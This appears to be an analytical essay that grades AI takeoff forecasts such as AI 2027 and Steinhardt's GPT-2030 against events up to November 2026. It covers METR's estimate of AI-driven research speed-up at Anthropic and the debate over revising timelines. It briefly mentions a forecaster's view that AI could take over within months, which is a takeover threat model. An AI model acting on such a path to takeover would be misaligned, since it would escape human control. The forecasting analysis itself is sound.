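The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a scenario makes ten predictions about revenue, all on schedule (a pace of 1), and one about research speed, with a pace of 0.2. The average pace is 0.93 across predictions but 0.6 across the two categories.

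By July 2026, new data had raised the 65 percent figure to about 75. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. They had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which AI 2027 had predicted badly. Dropping predictions whose date has passed is reasonable, but part of the rise may come from this change rather than from faster progress.

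### Stretching a story or shifting it

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the observed pace of progress, 65 percent of the pace in AI 2027, to adjust the scenario's later dates. In the scenario, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence happens during 2027. At the slower pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

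This method assumes that a delay keeps growing. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, found that events the story placed in August had essentially happened by the end of September. This could be a fixed delay of one month, which would move an event due in January 2027 to February, or a pace of five story months for every six real months, which would move it to May. The two readings would be easier to tell apart a year into the story, but AI 2027 also assumes that progress accelerates, so a pace measured during its slow opening may be a poor guide to the fast part.

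Lifland and Kokotajlo both worked on AI 2027, so they were grading their own work. That matters most for predictions without numbers. For example, AI 2027 predicted that coding agents would take instructions through Slack or Teams. They judged the spirit of this correct because people were using agents more autonomously, although they didn't think people had used them much through those two programs. A stricter grader could have marked the prediction wrong.

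I see little sign of flattery in the numbers, though.

 They chose 65 percent as their headline when they could have defended 75 or 84.

Their choice of comparison affected the result more than any leniency did. METR's 80 percent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their April 2025 timeline model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had originally shared, which contained the error that titotal found. Whether the prediction was accurate or clearly wrong therefore depends on which curve counts as the prediction.

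### The November 2026 revision

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues announced that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all". They inferred from the study a 1.7-fold speed-up attributable to AI, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on that measure.

Before the study, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. Afterward, all the forecasters expected a SAR in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

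The forecasters reached the new dates partly by filtering the simulated futures from their old model, each of which makes different assumptions about matters such as how fast AI improves at choosing experiments. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, under 4 percent of futures have a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November 2026. The forecasters keep only the futures that match METR's result and look at when a SAR arrives in them.

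The resulting median of February 2027 is so early because, in a typical surviving future, AI is already as good as a median researcher at choosing experiments in September 2026, and automation keeps speeding up progress after that.

They also tried simpler methods, most of which extend a single trend.

| What the method extends | Date for a SAR | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Progress stays at its recent pace |
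| Labour uplift reported by staff, exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff reports are accurate |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Automation does not speed up the trend |
| Extra research speed-up for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 | July if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, December if staff reports are right |
| Tom Davidson's model of the feedback loop | Sometime in 2027 | Improvements in software alone can sustain an explosion |

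The dates differ because the methods start from different measures and allow for different amounts of further acceleration. The uplift method gives the latest date partly because it leaves out the effect of automation on the trend. Lifland and colleagues think this measure may grow faster than exponentially, but also that staff may overstate how much AI helps them.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several use data from Anthropic and the METR study was the biggest single reason for the revision. The forecasters published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

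### What critics have said since

Much of the dispute is about the 1.7 figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

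If 1.4 is right and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, as METR estimated, the speed-up from AI is about 1.3. That would have surprised few people; according to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The case for such a large revision therefore depends on preferring METR's central estimate to 1.4, which is also reasonable.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who thought the METR report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is far more worried, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Other critics question how well METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on the company's cooperation.

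Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that training compute hadn't grown faster, but companies also spend on staff, data and experiments. If growth in that spending explains the acceleration, the acceleration is much weaker evidence about the feedback loop.

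In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks it is right to shorten timelines but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He thinks anyone who changed their mind a lot should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their pace of development. He adds that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can produce very different dates.

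Paul Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, changed his view more than Mowshowitz did. He now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants companies to pause.

### Behind on one link, ahead on another

In February, the speed-up from AI was among the measures on which reality was furthest behind AI 2027. One reason was that Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario. Nine months later, they estimated that the speed-up was five months ahead of AI 2027.

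AI's ability on real tasks seems to have fallen short of the AI 2027 scenario. Naam estimates from company data that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted OpenAI's reported figure upward to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. By his calculation, AI 2027's forecast for the length of real tasks AI could do was more than 100 times too high.

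These results could both be right. If so, AI 2027 was too optimistic about what models could do on their own and too pessimistic about how much weaker models would help researchers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a change of view in this direction, towards AI "being more useful at a lower level of capability". ("SWE" is short for software engineering.)

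An overall pace of 75 percent makes the scenario seem right but slow. It doesn't show which link in the scenario is wrong, and a reader has to know that to correct it. If models are weaker than expected but more helpful, today's speed-up could continue for a while and then stop at tasks that models still can't do alone. If models are as capable as predicted but companies were slow to use them, more speed-up might follow quickly.

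The average also leaves out predictions that can't be scored by pace. AI 2027 predicted that China would centralise its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

### Scoring GPT-2030 four years early

Steinhardt made his forecasts in 2023 for 2030, so late 2026 is about halfway. Some of his predictions already have a provisional score.

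| Forecast for 2030 | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems | Probably met |
| Superhuman at coding | Partly met |
| Works at five times human speed | Met for some current models |
| Works for several human-equivalent days before it needs help | Depends on the task |
| Could do 1.8 million years of work for the cost of its training | Not yet scorable |
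| Learns 2,500 years' worth in a day | Not yet scorable |
| 40 percent chance that a general-purpose model can assemble a scale-replica Ferrari | Not yet scorable |

The mathematics score is based on a result from November 2026, when Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

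If the result stands, it goes well beyond beating most mathematicians at a well-posed problem, though a person was involved. It differs somewhat from Steinhardt's test of five randomly chosen theorems, because a model could solve one famous problem after enormous effort and still have uneven results on a random sample.

The score for coding and working time depends on which tasks we count. Redwood Research estimates that the 50 percent time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify as on METR's tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks, so its horizon on the easily verified ones would be about 240 hours, or six working weeks, far beyond Steinhardt's several days. By Naam's figures for everyday work inside AI companies, models fall far short of even one day.

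The size of the gap between benchmarks and everyday work is disputed. Redwood Research puts it at a factor of 2 or 3 and did not see it growing quickly. Naam gets a factor of 33 for OpenAI and says it is growing. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because they use different data and Naam's is for 80 percent success. Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A constant factor of 33 is a lag of only five doublings, or 22 months at METR's rate since 2023, but a growing gap could delay long autonomous projects far more.

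None of these figures measures exactly what Steinhardt predicted. A model that fails half of its 12-hour tasks may have gone wrong in the first hour or the last, and the time horizon doesn't show when a person should have stepped in.

His forecast that GPT-2030 would run at five times human speed is easier to score. In April 2023, he measured GPT-4 at about human speed and GPT-3.5 at about three times human speed. Some models can now run well above five times human speed, though a model as large as GPT-2030 might not.

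Checking his estimates of total work and of learning requires figures that companies mostly keep private, and an agreed way to compare a model's experience with a person's. The Ferrari forecast will have a clear outcome in 2030, but neither outcome could show that 40 percent was wrong, because judging a probability takes many forecasts made with similar confidence.

A forecast that comes true early also got the date wrong. If models could prove theorems better than most mathematicians by 2026, Steinhardt was right about the ability, but his date was about four years too late. Kokotajlo had predicted that GPT-2030 would come early because weaker models would speed up research, but that can't explain most of the gap. Even if AI had made research progress 1.7 times as fast for the whole of the past year, it would have saved only about eight months. Most of the gap must come from trends that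 were steeper than Steinhardt expected, or from mathematics being easier for AI than he thought.

### What a hit shows

In 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario for the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander claims in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists exceptions. The scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in 2024 and AI winning at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not appear.

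This is still an impressive record for something written before ChatGPT. Nardo sorts the claims by subject and finds that the technical ones mostly held up. Kokotajlo expected chatbots to write notes to themselves and then become agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture. For example, the internet did not split into separate ideological versions, and he says he was probably wrong about AI changing people's political views.

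The record is therefore a reason to trust his extrapolations of technical trends, but a much weaker reason to trust the later parts of AI 2027, in which governments respond to AI and superintelligences rebuild industry. Nardo thinks politics, economics and culture will increasingly determine how AI develops, and notes that the AI Futures Project's models assume a political response instead of predicting one.

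Early predictions that come true can also fit several theories equally well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts with a 20 percent chance of fast takeoff, 40 percent for steady progress without one, and 40 percent for AI levelling off soon. Suppose also that AI 2027's early predictions had an 80 percent chance of coming true under either fast takeoff or steady progress, but only 20 percent if AI was levelling off. After the predictions come true, the probabilities become 29 percent for fast takeoff, 57 percent for steady progress and 14 percent for levelling off. The reader should take fast takeoff more seriously, but it is still only half as likely as steady progress, as it was before.

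We can test those two theories against each other only where they lead to different predictions. Higher benchmark scores are expected under both, but a speed-up that keeps growing while compute grows at a steady rate is expected under only one. This is why METR's study changed so many forecasts, despite its redactions.

We should also ask how we came to hear of a successful forecaster. If 100 people had written detailed scenarios in 2021, one might have looked very good by luck, and people would remember that one. This objection is weaker for AI 2027, because people knew about its authors before the dates in the scenario arrived and could test them on new predictions.

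Failed predictions need the same care. China hasn't centralised its AI companies, which is evidence about the scenario's account of Chinese politics but has little bearing on whether AI can speed up research. The unexpectedly low SWE-bench scores bear more directly on the technical forecast, but other forecasters made a similar mistake. Forecasters in one survey predicted a top score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, and the actual top score was 81 percent.

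### Vague predictions and moving dates

AI 2027 said that the agents of 2025 would function "more like employees". A scenario deserves little credit for getting such a claim right, because it's hard to say what would have made it false. An agent that follows written instructions but needs constant checking could be judged either like an employee or unlike one.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027 at all, but called for a more precise prediction, with intermediate predictions that people could check sooner. It proposed a definition of "powerful AI" clear enough for events to prove the prediction wrong, and argued that the prediction would fail.

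A more precise forecast is easier to test but more likely to be wrong. Nardo observes that *AI 2027* is in one way less precise than *What 2026 Looks Like*, although a team spent months on it and it looked only about two years ahead. *AI 2027* gives broad ranges of dates, which depend on whether companies coordinate to slow down. A range is more honest than a single date, but graders then have to score the probabilities rather than check whether the story came true.

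Forecasters should also keep their old predictions on the record. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous one. By November 2026, its forecasters expected a SAR, a harder milestone, in 2027. Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, but nobody should get full credit for predicting both 2027 and the early 2030s. The December model will still have missed if a SAR arrives in 2027, and having once made a more cautious forecast won't make the November revision correct if one doesn't.

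A simple way to score a series of forecasts like this is to record the probability the forecasters gave an outcome on each date, then compare each probability with the result. This rewards a forecaster who moved towards the truth early and penalises one who moved away from it, even if both ended with the same forecast.

### When a forecast changes what people do

A takeoff scenario might affect what happens, because a government or company that reads it might act on it. Lifland and colleagues hope that companies will respond with an industry-wide pause and that governments will follow with an international agreement. Either could stop a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) from arriving in 2027.

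Publishing a scenario could also hasten what it warns about. An executive who reads that the first company to automate its research will pull far ahead might put more chips into automating research, and a government might decide that it has to win the race. We can't measure the net effect of AI 2027 because we can't observe what would have happened if nobody had published it.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. As Mowshowitz points out, timelines get longer if companies or governments act together to limit progress.

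The November forecast allows for this by assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments impose a year-long pause in early 2027 and no SAR arrives, the forecast will be untested rather than wrong. But the forecasters could also use that condition to excuse a bad forecast. If one company delays a model by a month and a SAR still hasn't arrived by 2028, they could blame the delay. To prevent this, they would have to say in advance how long a pause must last, and how many companies must join it, before it counts as substantial.
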